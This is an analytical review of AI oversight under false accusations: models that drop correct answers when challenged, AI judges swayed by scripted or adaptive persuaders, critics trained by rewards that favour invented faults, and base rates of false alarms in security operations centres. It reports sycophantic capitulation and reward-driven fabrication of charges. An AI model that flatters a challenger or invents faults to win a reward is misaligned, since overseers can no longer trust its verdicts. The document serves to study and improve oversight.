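A false charge can succeed without convincing a judge if the defender gives in. Researchers test this by telling a model that its correct answer is wrong and asking again. The charge that takes the least effort is "Are you sure?", which contains no evidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which this question made chat models drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording.

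More recent models also differ widely. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, asked nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions and challenged every correct answer eight times. Their counts imply that gpt-oss-120B gave up 5% of its correct answers at least once, compared with 6% for GPT-5.1, 13% for GPT-5.2, 40% for DeepSeek-R1 and 52% for Claude 4.5. Claude had the highest accuracy before the challenges, so knowing more answers didn't make it better at defending them. About half the time that it gave up a correct answer, it later returned to it, but in an oversight scheme the judge might already have ruled by then.

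Newer models tend to give way less often under pressure. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies in conversations where a user insists, begs or flatters. The more capable a model was on a public index, the less often it gave way, with a rank correlation of about −0.65, but some of the conversations were about improper requests rather than facts. In *SPINE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 gave way least among the commercial models, but all the models gave way more often as the conversation went on. They resisted unethical requests better than false factual assumptions. The paper's explanation is that training penalizes models for endorsing stereotypes but does not similarly teach them to keep defending a correct fact.

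False challenges tend to work better when they make a specific false claim than when they appeal to authority or only express doubt. In the experiment by Li, Krishnan and Padman, claiming to be an expert was the least effective challenge overall, while suggesting a particular wrong answer was among the most effective for every model. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), models that handle both images and text adopted a wrong answer 58% of the time when the user simply stated it, compared with 45% when the user appealed to authority and 40% when the user appealed to other people's opinions. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while false counter-claims turned 13% to 27.5% of correct judgments into incorrect ones.

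An accuser therefore does better by being specific, which takes only a few more words. But specific charges are easier to check, so being specific could hurt the accuser if the judge checks them. None of these three experiments measured the effect of invented citations, which might be more dangerous because looking up a source takes much longer than making one up.

### Repeated challenges to an AI judge

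Researchers at Meta applied the same kind of pressure to AI judges in *Jagged Judges* (2026). Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged texts on questions such as whether they were safe, toxic or written by AI. The researchers then disputed each verdict up to ten times, with no one arguing in its defense. Asking a judge again without disputing its verdict changed 2% to 9% of verdicts. A single scripted challenge changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, hardly more than asking again did.

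Repeating the same mild challenge had little effect. After ten rounds, about 20% of verdicts had changed, nearly all in the first two. Claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed was more effective, but it also stopped working after about four rounds. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) likewise found repetition the least effective kind of pressure on the three models it tested.

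An AI persuader that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies had changed about 20% of verdicts after one round and about 50% after ten. If every round had an independent 20% chance of success, ten rounds would have changed 89%. Some verdicts are much harder to change than others, so the formula for many independent charges overstates the danger here, even for an accuser that adapts.

Under scripted pressure, between 56% and 63% of the judge's changes of verdict were away from the truth. Under the adaptive persuader, 70% were. These figures are less bad than they sound, because a judge that starts out right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and changes verdicts at random will make 60% of its changes for the worse. They still suggest that a judge gains nothing by yielding to this kind of pressure.

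The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases, which makes the judges look weaker. In an ordinary sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive persuader did just as well as before. Verdicts were most likely to change when the nine models had disagreed at the start. Checking for this disagreement takes fairly few resources, so an overseer could send such cases to a person before anyone challenges the verdict.

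### More room to reply

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) varied how much models could write in response to the same challenge. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then read the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The limit on their replies was either 96 tokens (roughly 70 words) or 1,024 tokens, and they gave a final answer after replying.

Qwen3-4B abandoned 8% of its correct answers when its replies were short and 14% when they were long. It corrected 12% of its wrong answers with short replies and 43% with long ones. The extra space helped it find its own mistakes but didn't protect its correct answers. On a set of easier science questions, it abandoned 3.6% of its correct answers at either length. This suggests that giving defenders more room may not protect them, though a stronger model with an actual accusation to rebut might use the space better.

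Lee also gives a rule for when challenging every answer does more good than harm. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

which is positive only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 76%, and the model started at 66%, so the challenges raised its accuracy. If it had started at 90% and reacted in the same way, they would have lowered its accuracy by about 8 points. Challenging everything becomes more harmful as the work improves, unless the defender also becomes firmer. On the science questions, the model rarely abandoned a correct answer, so the threshold was 93%.

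The benefit depends on the model being able to correct itself. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made correct answers wrong without making wrong answers correct. If so, the threshold is zero and every such challenge does harm on average. The paper studied short factual answers, and thinking for longer may not help a model recall a fact. The effect of challenges also varies with model size. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that in the smallest models of two families, challenges made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct, but the two effects were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

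It is hard to make a model keep its correct answers without also making it keep its wrong ones. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason, which had no measurable effect. Altering the model's internal activity stopped it from abandoning correct answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell from 14% to under 2%. When Li, Krishnan and Padman gave models estimates of the models' own confidence, random numbers worked better than the real estimates.

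### Groups that talk a correct member round

In a group, several models can challenge the same correct answer at once. Carro and colleagues had panels of three to seven judges discuss a debate before deciding. When all the judges on an AI panel were the same model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right had been more confident beforehand. On panels of different models, minorities corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

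Neither discussion nor voting significantly improved the AI panels' accuracy. For people, the best method was a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. An advantage of voting is that nobody has to defend a correct answer against the rest of the group. But Carro and colleagues didn't give each majority member a larger allowance or make the majority's arguments take more effort to answer, so their results are mainly about conformity.

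### A direct test of the asymmetry

These experiments each vary part of what matters:

| Experiment | Accuser's allowance | Defender's allowance | Judge's effort | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Same throughout, and may agree | With or without rebuttals | Same throughout | Both kinds of wrong verdict |
| Carro and colleagues | Three turns of 100 words | Same as the accuser's | One judge or several | Accuracy |
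| Arcadia Alignment | Best of 1 to 10 critiques | With or without a rebuttal | With or without reasoning | Accuracy of the chosen solution |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | 50 to 150 words, or no limit | With or without a rebuttal | Normal or reduced | Combined score for verdicts |
| Lee | One challenge | 96 to 1,024 tokens | No separate judge | Answers abandoned and corrected |
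| Li, Krishnan and Padman | Eight challenges | Same throughout | No separate judge | Correct answers abandoned |
| *Jagged Judges* | One to ten challenges | No defender | Same throughout | Verdicts changed |

None of these experiments measures how often the judge rejects sound work as the number of accusations rises and the defender's and judge's limits stay fixed. A fairly simple experiment could do this with 400 programs, half of them correct and half containing a bug, with hidden tests to identify the faulty ones. The accuser must argue that every program is faulty and may make 1, 5, 25 or 125 accusations of up to 40 words each. The judge always has 5,000 tokens for its reasoning. The defender always has 1,000 words in total, which allows 200 words per accusation when there are five but only eight when there are 125.

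If a judge wrongly upholds 2% of false charges and its errors are independent, it would wrongly reject 2% of correct programs after one charge against each, 10% after five, 40% after 25 and 92% after 125. The rate would rise more slowly if the errors were correlated, but it could rise faster because the defender has limited space to reply. A test with 200 correct programs would be able to detect a difference between 2% and 10%.

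Two further versions would help to explain any increase in wrongful rejections. In the first, the defender's and the judge's allowances grow with the number of charges. If wrongful rejections still rise, the accuser is benefiting from more chances with a fallible judge. If they stop rising, the work of answering and judging the charges caused the increase. In the second, the accuser makes only one charge but can use as many words as 5, 25 or 125 charges would take. This would show how much of the effect comes from the judge's preference for long texts.

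The researchers would also have to decide what happens to charges that the defender has no room to answer. They could run the experiment twice, once upholding these charges and once dismissing them. They would need the programs with bugs to measure the errors each rule causes, since a judge who dismissed every charge would make no mistakes on correct programs. A final version could require every charge to include an input on which the program fails, and have a computer run the program on that input before the judge sees the charge. That should remove most false charges, but it would also remove true ones when the accuser can't find a failing input.

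The main experiment and the two versions that explain an increase would take about 12,000 model calls, with one call each for the accuser, the defender and the judge. Some of these calls would be long, but Arcadia spent only about $500 on the 52,500 calls it made for each question it studied.

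## Experiments in training AI critics to make true charges

Researchers can also try to train a critic not to make false charges, but simple rewards encourage invented charges as well as true ones. Suppose a critic reviews programs that each contain one planted bug, and it earns a point if its report mentions the bug. In one program it has five suspicions, with a 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 2% chance of being the planted bug. Reporting only the first earns 0.4 points on average, while reporting all five earns 0.77. At least four of the five charges are false, but the critic loses no points for them. After enough training, it will probably list five suspicions for programs without bugs too.

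A penalty for each false charge would make the critic drop its weaker charges. But someone has to find out which charges are false, and that may take as much work as reviewing the program.

### Longer critiques at OpenAI

In an early attempt at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the altered code and rated them on whether they mentioned the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or included nitpicks or imaginary bugs. A second model learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings, and its predictions became CriticGPT's reward.

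The contractors had instructions to prefer accurate and concise critiques, so this reward discouraged false charges, at least when they noticed them. The planted bugs helped the contractors agree on which critique was better, and critics trained without such bugs did much worse. But planting bugs also meant that CriticGPT practised mostly on code that had bugs to find.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the human reviewers made far fewer nitpicks and false bug reports.

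*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* also measured how the length of a critique affects its accuracy. For each piece of code, a search generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + *λ* × (number of passages criticized).

Four settings of *λ* produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five criticized passages. The longer critiques missed fewer serious problems but contained more spurious claims. Similarly, models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate, expensive round of data collection for each.

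People could improve on this trade-off. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments. The critiques they produced contained fewer false charges than CriticGPT's own and didn't miss more problems.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor read the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT therefore probably found real problems that people had missed, but about three quarters of its critiques of these answers revealed nothing serious. The 24% may also include false charges that the second contractor believed.

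### A reward for the right grade

The Chinese company DeepSeek met a related problem with mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic on competition problems. Experts graded each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The critic had to summarize any faults and then predict the grade. Its first reward was

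*F* × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|),

where *s* is the expert's grade, *s*′ is the critic's and *F* is 1 if the report follows the required format and 0 otherwise.

This reward protects sound proofs, because a critic that gives a perfect proof a 0 gets nothing. But the reward doesn't depend on which faults the critic lists. If a proof has a fatal flaw on its second page, the critic can invent a different one on the first page, grade the proof 0 and still get the full reward.

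The reward can even encourage such inventions. Suppose the critic can't find anything wrong with a proof but has learned that 60% of similar proofs have a fatal flaw and the rest are perfect. A grade of 0 gets an average reward of 0.6, a grade of 0.5 gets 0.5, and a grade of 1 gets 0.4. The critic does best by giving a 0, and then it has to describe some fault to go with the grade.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) reports the same weakness in critics that decide whether an image matches its description. If the reward depends only on the verdict, a critic can do well by guessing. The paper's remedy is to make the critic draw a box around the fault, so that a fixed rule can score the box. Faults in proofs are rarely so easy for a rule to recognize.

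### Checking the critic's charges

Shao and colleagues instead added a second check, called meta-verification, which asks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the grade. Experts scored a set of the critic's reports in this way, and a meta-verifier learned to predict their scores. The critic's reward became

*F* × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *M*,

where *M* is the meta-verifier's score for the report, from 0 to 1. An invented fault with the right grade now earns nothing if the meta-verifier recognizes the invention.

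On proofs kept out of training, the average quality of the critic's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. But the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied part of the reward, so they would also have risen if the critic had learned to invent faults that the meta-verifier accepts. The unchanged accuracy of the grades doesn't rule this out, because a critic can reach the right grade by citing an imaginary fault. Experts could test for it by scoring a sample of reports from before and after the change without knowing which are which.

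When the model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them, it had the opposite fault and tended to call them correct even if the critic easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore gave the proof 76% of the total reward and the self-assessment 24%. A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately rates it as worthless can get a reward of 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect gets nothing. The accuser and the judge have less to do when the defender acknowledges its real mistakes.

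### Labels from repeated checks

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the grading of new training examples:

1. The critic writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, the model checks it *m* times. The analysis is valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least *k* valid analyses give the lowest grade that any analysis gave, the proof receives that grade.
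4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof receives a 1. Experts grade the remaining proofs, or the researchers discard them.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its grades agreed well with experts' grades, but they don't give the rate of agreement.

Suppose a sound proof gets 64 analyses, each with a 10% chance of reporting an imaginary fatal flaw. Each report gets five checks, and each check has a 20% chance of wrongly confirming it. If it takes three valid analyses to condemn a proof and all errors are independent, the procedure grades the proof as sound 69% of the time, sets it aside 30% of the time and condemns it 0.6% of the time.

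If the imaginary flaw is convincing enough that each check confirms it 80% of the time, the procedure rejects the sound proof about 95% of the time. Repeating the checks removes false charges that the checker usually rejects, but makes those it usually confirms more likely to succeed.

Repeating the original check may work as well as checking the critic. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each step of mathematical solutions. One method ran the check 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. The other had the model check a solution once, criticize its own check and then revise it. Both gave better training data than a single check, but voting worked best. On 788 steps that the researchers annotated, voting agreed with them 89% of the time and a single check 76% of the time. The comparison between the two methods somewhat favours voting, because voting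 used more computation and the model had no special training in criticizing its own checks.

### When the defender can rewrite

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek's system kept revising a proof until it passed 64 checks in a row or ran out of rounds. If each check had an independent 1% chance of raising a false objection, a sound proof would pass all 64 only 53% of the time, and at 5%, less than 4% of the time. Even so, the system produced complete proofs for 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition, according to the experts who graded them.

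The critic can't have rejected every sound proof, but it may have rejected many, because the search had up to 16 rounds to find proofs it would approve. Such rejections matter less than they would for a human author, because an AI system can easily rewrite a proof.

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used only prompts to have a model solve olympiad problems, list the faults in its solution and, optionally, review the list to delete false charges. If the solver rejected a remaining charge, it could rewrite the solution to avoid the misunderstanding. The system accepted only solutions that passed five checks, and it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Huang and Yang found that the critic rarely missed serious errors but sometimes reported "gaps" that no mathematician would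 worry about. They didn't measure how often this happened.

### A witness for every charge

An alternative to training a critic is to restrict the charges it can make. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* to compare AI models on mathematics that people may be unable to grade. Their method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, accepts an answer unless a critic proves a specific fault in it.

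Eight models each wrote one question, with their own answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352. The other models could challenge a question or its author's answer, and a single upheld challenge removed the question. The models then tried to answer the surviving questions, and each question's author critiqued the answers.

The critic must support every charge with a witness, such as a counterexample or an invalid step. The critic and the defender may debate for up to five turns each. Uninvolved models then rule only on the charge, not on whether the whole answer is right. If these models disagree, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decides.

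Of about 620 charges against answers, the AI judges upheld 566, rejected 10 and sent 44 to people. The final results imply that people upheld about 27 of the 44, so about 4% of all the charges failed.

That figure probably overstates the critics' accuracy. The judges counted a critique as upheld even if only some of its claims were right, so a false charge could succeed alongside a true one. They were also told to treat a concession by the defender as confirming the charge, although AI models often give up correct answers when challenged.

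Marro and colleagues checked the critics against GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight critics. It agreed with between 88% and 96% of their critiques, depending on the critic. GPT-3.5, the weakest critic, answered only 16% of questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of its critiques. The researchers conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

The figures don't quite support this. Marro and colleagues also give each critic an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. All eight scores are almost exactly what they would be if the sample contained no answers that both the critic and GPT-5.4 considered sound. The agreement rates therefore seem to measure precision, and a critic that reported only the most obvious errors could score well. The result is still encouraging because it suggests that only 4% to 12% of the critiques were wrong, but it doesn't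 measure how many errors the critics missed.

Weak models also seemed to be reliable judges, since all eight models, including GPT-3.5, usually agreed with the human rulings. Replacing people with any one of them left the models' ranking almost unchanged, but people had ruled on only 61 charges in the main experiment, so changing the judge could affect few of the 1,897 results behind the ranking. In one published case, GPT-3.5 explained that the charge was valid but then ruled for the defender, who had admitted confusing two measures of an operator's size.

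Even with witnesses, human judges spent about 90 hours ruling on charges. That averages about 29 minutes per charge if the total covers all 186 they judged, including those from preliminary work, or about an hour and a half if it covers only the 61 from the main experiment.

### Whether the critics had a reason to flood

Marro and colleagues added a rule that a critique could lose solely for making too many claims. They wanted to stop critics from listing many weak objections in the hope that one would succeed, but they never had to use the rule.

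The critics had little reason to flood the judges with claims. The prompt asked them to verify an answer and allowed them to call it correct. Each critic then checked its own critique for accuracy and revised it up to five times if necessary. Nobody trained the critics to win, so the experiment shows only that models with neutral instructions don't flood the judges.

A model trained to win under these rules would have a strong incentive to object to every answer. The defender wins whether the critic accepts an answer or makes a charge that the judges reject, so the critic loses nothing by objecting. Even a small chance of fooling the judges would make a false charge worthwhile. Subtracting points for rejected charges would remove this incentive.

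Limiting the number of claims would help even if the critic ignored its score, because the critic would have fewer chances to fool the judge. When one serious fault is enough to reject an answer, an honest critic loses little by reporting only its five best claims. In code review, where someone has to fix every bug, the limit should apply to each round instead of the whole review. The judge also has to count each allegation separately, or the critic will pack ten of them into one long claim.

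A limit on the number of charges can still leave the defender with a lot of work. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted serious errors in scientific papers and let models name up to ten suspect passages in each. GPT-5, the best model tested, found 39.1% of the errors. If it used all ten guesses every time, an author would have to read about 26 passages for each planted error it found. Some of the other passages might contain real errors too, but a limit of ten is too high for a critic this weak.

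### False alarms on proofs and papers

More recent critics make fewer false charges. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. They planted 357 errors in copies of the papers and also had the AI reviewers assess the originals. Most reviewers had false-positive rates below 10%, and mathematical objections were the main source of false alarms.

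Some reviewers achieved these low rates while still finding most of the planted errors in the machine learning papers. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81%, and the researchers' own system, Skepthical, found 77%. Two small models trained on human reviews found less than 3%, so a false-positive rate means little without the share of errors found. The false-positive count also included only definite allegations, although an author may also have to answer vague or tentative ones.

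An unaltered paper may contain real errors, so Zubeldia and colleagues had to check each objection before calling it false. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead uses mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error, and counts every objection that doesn't identify that error as false. Some of these objections may concern real errors that the authors never noticed or reported, so the paper's false alarm rates are upper limits.

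Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested whether a charge is easier to check than a whole solution. When gpt-oss-120b judged whole solutions to research-level mathematics problems, it had a 68% chance of rating a random flawed solution as more suspect than a random valid one. Its chance of rating a charge that identified a serious error above a false or minor charge was 90%. The difference is large, although the two tasks use different items and some of the false charges may have been easy to recognize.

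Their system, OSVerify, uses this advantage. One part searches for possible errors in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller pieces of it. A second part decides whether each possible error is imaginary, minor or serious. (*To Err Is Human* (2025) divides the work similarly to look for mistakes in published AI papers.) OSVerify rejects a solution if the second part confirms even one charge, so a longer list of charges gives it more chances to reject valid work. To limit this, Nie and colleagues raised the standard for confirming a charge until the system rejected at most 5% of valid solutions. This requires a set of solutions whose validity is already known.

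The researchers compared OSVerify with repeated votes on the whole solution, and also trained its second part on examples of serious and unfounded charges. The table shows the results with gpt-oss-120b on problems from the Putnam competition. The last column is calculated by assuming that 5% of the solutions are valid and that each method rejects 5% of the valid ones.

| Method | Flawed solutions rejected | Solutions an expert reads per valid one found |
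|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes | 38% | 13.3 |
| OSVerify | 70% | 6.9 |
| OSVerify with a trained checker | 90% | 3.1 |

Training mattered most when Nie and colleagues allowed no valid solution to be rejected. Under that limit, the untrained version rejected no flawed solutions, because it assigned some false charges as much confidence as any true ones. The trained version rejected 86% of the flawed solutions. Training helped less on research-level problems, where it raised the share of flawed solutions rejected from 58% to 62% when up to 5% of valid solutions could be rejected. OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the team examined.

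### Where checking a charge isn't easier

Checking a critic's charge saves work when the charge narrows what the judge has to read, and saves the most when a computer can do the checking. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compared a fixed program with AI judges on the same recorded evidence for research claims. The program found all 553 planted faults, while the AI judges found 58% to 62%. Neither raised a false alarm on 19 valid cases, but with so few cases the true rate could still be as high as 15%. The faults were all variations on two papers, so the results may not hold more widely.

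Many faults cannot be shown with a short piece of evidence that a judge can easily check. Marro and colleagues mention subjective judgments and claims that something exists when nobody has constructed an example. A critic who says that a literature review left out important evidence may be able to name a missing paper, but the judge has to know the field to decide whether the omission matters. Checking whether an author misrepresented a source requires reading that source. Skepthical found 47% of the planted citation errors in the astrophysics papers because it always retrieved the cited papers. No other reviewer found more than 27%.

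The benchmark by Marro and colleagues also lets a critic charge that an answer is too obscure to check, and the critic wins if the judges agree. This stops a defender from hiding a flaw in a long, unclear argument. But a critic can easily say that a step needs more explanation, and the defender of a correct answer may have to add pages of detail to refute the charge. Marro and colleagues cite the proofs about doubly-efficient debate to support local checking, but in those proofs the defender has already written out every step.

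A critic also doesn't help when it can't find the fault. OpenAI's contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a difficult programming problem, without running the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4 model didn't significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspected this was because they had generated many solutions to find convincing wrong ones, but only one critique for each. A meta-verifier couldn't have corrected this, because it checks only the charges a critic makes.

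For essays and other open-ended writing, there may be no agreed answer to check against. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic with a reward from an AI judge. The judge checks whether a criticism addresses a real weakness, whether the writer acts on it and whether the revision improves that aspect of the text. The first and last conditions help avoid rewarding baseless criticisms that the writer acts on anyway, but only if the judge can recognize a real weakness.

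### Errors that critic and checker share

A second model can't remove a false charge if it makes the same mistake as the first. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude propose results in economic theory while OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them. Codex exposed three false claims, but it also raised false objections that a person had to sort out. Koren warns that the pair would miss any error that both models make. This was a single worked example, so it can't show how common shared errors are.

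DeepSeek's critic and meta-verifier are especially likely to share errors because one model did both jobs after the first stage of training. The final model also wrote the proofs. If it misunderstands a theorem, it may write a flawed proof and then approve it 64 times. It may also reject a sound proof for violating a condition the theorem doesn't have, and then confirm its own objection.

Zubeldia and colleagues reduced this risk by using AI judges from three companies for many objections and running code to check numerical ones. But they checked mathematical objections with the same component that Skepthical uses to find them. A mistake in that component could both produce a false objection and confirm it, which would make Skepthical's false-positive rate look too low. Models from different companies can also share errors if they learned from the same textbooks and websites.

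Experts can estimate how many shared errors remain by checking a random sample of the charges that both models accepted and another of the work that both passed. If they find no false charges in a sample of 300, probably fewer than 1% of the charges that both models accepted are false. The experts have to review these cases without seeing the models' verdicts, or they may repeat the models' errors.

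## False alarms in security operations centres

Computer security teams have been sorting true accusations from false ones for decades. A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks. The accusations are alerts, which programs raise when network traffic or system logs match a set of rules. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analysts. Junior analysts do the triage, deciding which alerts deserve a closer look. The second tier investigates the incidents they pass on, and the third does forensic work and hunts for hidden threats.

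### One alert from detection to closure

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs an attack on the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center has more than 17,000 users and a nine-person SOC. In November 2021, an intruder got into a database server through an account that had no password.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
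| 10 November, 03:42 | The intruder connects to the server. No alert. |
| 03:44 | The intruder downloads three files. The server scans 250 outside machines within five seconds, which raises the first alert. |
| 07:11 | An analyst recognizes the attack and cuts the server off. |
| About 08:10 | Outside security companies confirm that one of the files is malicious. |
| About 18:00 | The team blocks outside access to the database software on certain servers. |
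| 23 December | The team restores a copy of the server for forensic analysis. |

Detection took two minutes and triage almost three and a half hours. The forensic work began six weeks later, which isn't unusual. For the 28 attacks since 2016 with recorded times, investigations took 53 days on average.

By the time the analyst stepped in, the attack had raised about 1,100 alerts, while an average machine on the network raised 0.14 in four hours. But the centre received nearly 18,000 alerts that day. The intruder had also scanned the network on five days about a month earlier, and each scan raised an alert that didn't stand out from the rest.

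False alarms may not be the main reason for the delay, because the attack happened at night, when fewer analysts were on duty. In 20 years of records, Yang and colleagues found that more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but that staff discovered most of the attacks during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 in the morning.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) uses a figure of 12 alerts per analyst per hour, or five minutes each. Much of the work of closing a false alert is finding the innocent explanation, which somebody else may know. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an analyst at a security operations centre (SOC) describes a sudden surge of unusual network traffic. The networking team sat right next to the analysts but couldn't explain it either. Someone had installed a new security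 tool without telling the SOC.

### Axelsson's calculation

In 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson showed that most alarms can be false even when the detector is very good. Let *B* be the base rate of malicious records. Let *D* be the share of malicious records that raise an alarm, and *F* the share of harmless records that do. The share of alarms that are true is then

*BD* / (*BD* + (1 − *B*)*F*).

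Suppose a network produces a million records a day, 20 of them malicious, and a detector catches all 20. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, it also raises about 10 false alarms a day, and about two thirds of its alarms are true. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are true. At five minutes each, the false alarms take 50 minutes a day to check in the first case and 83 hours in the second.

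Missed attacks make much less difference to the share of alarms that are true. If the first detector caught only 70% of the malicious records, 58% of its alarms would still be true. To make alarms trustworthy, designers mainly have to reduce *F*, which may mean missing more attacks.

Erbacher applied the same reasoning to an organization that receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day, with a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of data packets. The detector would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour, and examining them would take almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. This is a worst case, because it counts every flagged packet as a separate alarm. Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller when a detector analyses whole connections. Some researchers reply that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, but Erbacher says nobody has validated this.

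### What analysts mean by 99%

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC workers and interviewed 21 at seven centres. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms and two disagreed. The study's title comes from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This was one person's estimate, and others varied widely. One survey respondent said 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200 were legitimate.

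Most of the alarms in that 99% were what analysts call benign triggers, where the rule correctly detects what it is supposed to detect but the organization has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java will keep raising alerts at a company that knows it runs old software. Other alarms were mistakes by the tools. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale raised an alarm about a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command.

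A better rule would prevent the furniture alarms, but no general rule can determine whether a company has a good reason to run old Java. An AI code reviewer can have the same problem. It may correctly report that a function doesn't handle negative numbers, even though the rest of the program never passes it one.

The interviews also suggest why analysts pass on so many alarms. Some of the centres monitor other companies' networks for a fee, and their analysts are afraid of missing something and looking incompetent. An engineer said that they tend to report a lot to be safe, much like the banks in Takáts's model. The interviews are good evidence of how analysts think, but not of how common false alarms are, because the researchers relied on managers to find willing participants.

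### Measured rates and survey figures

Yang and colleagues studied records of 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022. For the last 20 months of that period, they worked with the centre's analysts to sort the alerts by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |

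The precision of these alerts is at least 27% if failed attacks count as true alarms, but only about 1 in 13,000 if just successful attacks count. The database attack raised 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks. The other two successful attacks in those months raised the remaining 13, or about one in a million of all alerts.

Ndichu and colleagues define the "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts about which no analyst makes a decision. The Illinois figures give a rough idea of how high it can get. About 13,800 alerts a day remained after automatic blocking. Examining each for five minutes would take about 1,150 hours, but nine people working eight hours a day have only 72. Even if they did nothing else, they could examine only about 6% of the alerts one by one, so they must have handled the rest in batches or not at all.

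Despite their number, the network alerts also missed attacks. Of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, the centre learned of four from account owners or other sources.

Figures from security companies are often much less extreme. *Alert fatigue explained*, a page by Vectra AI, which sells detection products, cites a 2026 report by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia in which 46% of alerts were false. Erbacher cites a survey of executives by the security company FireEye that put the share at 52%. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 2,303 security workers, 51% of whom felt their team had too many alerts to cope with.

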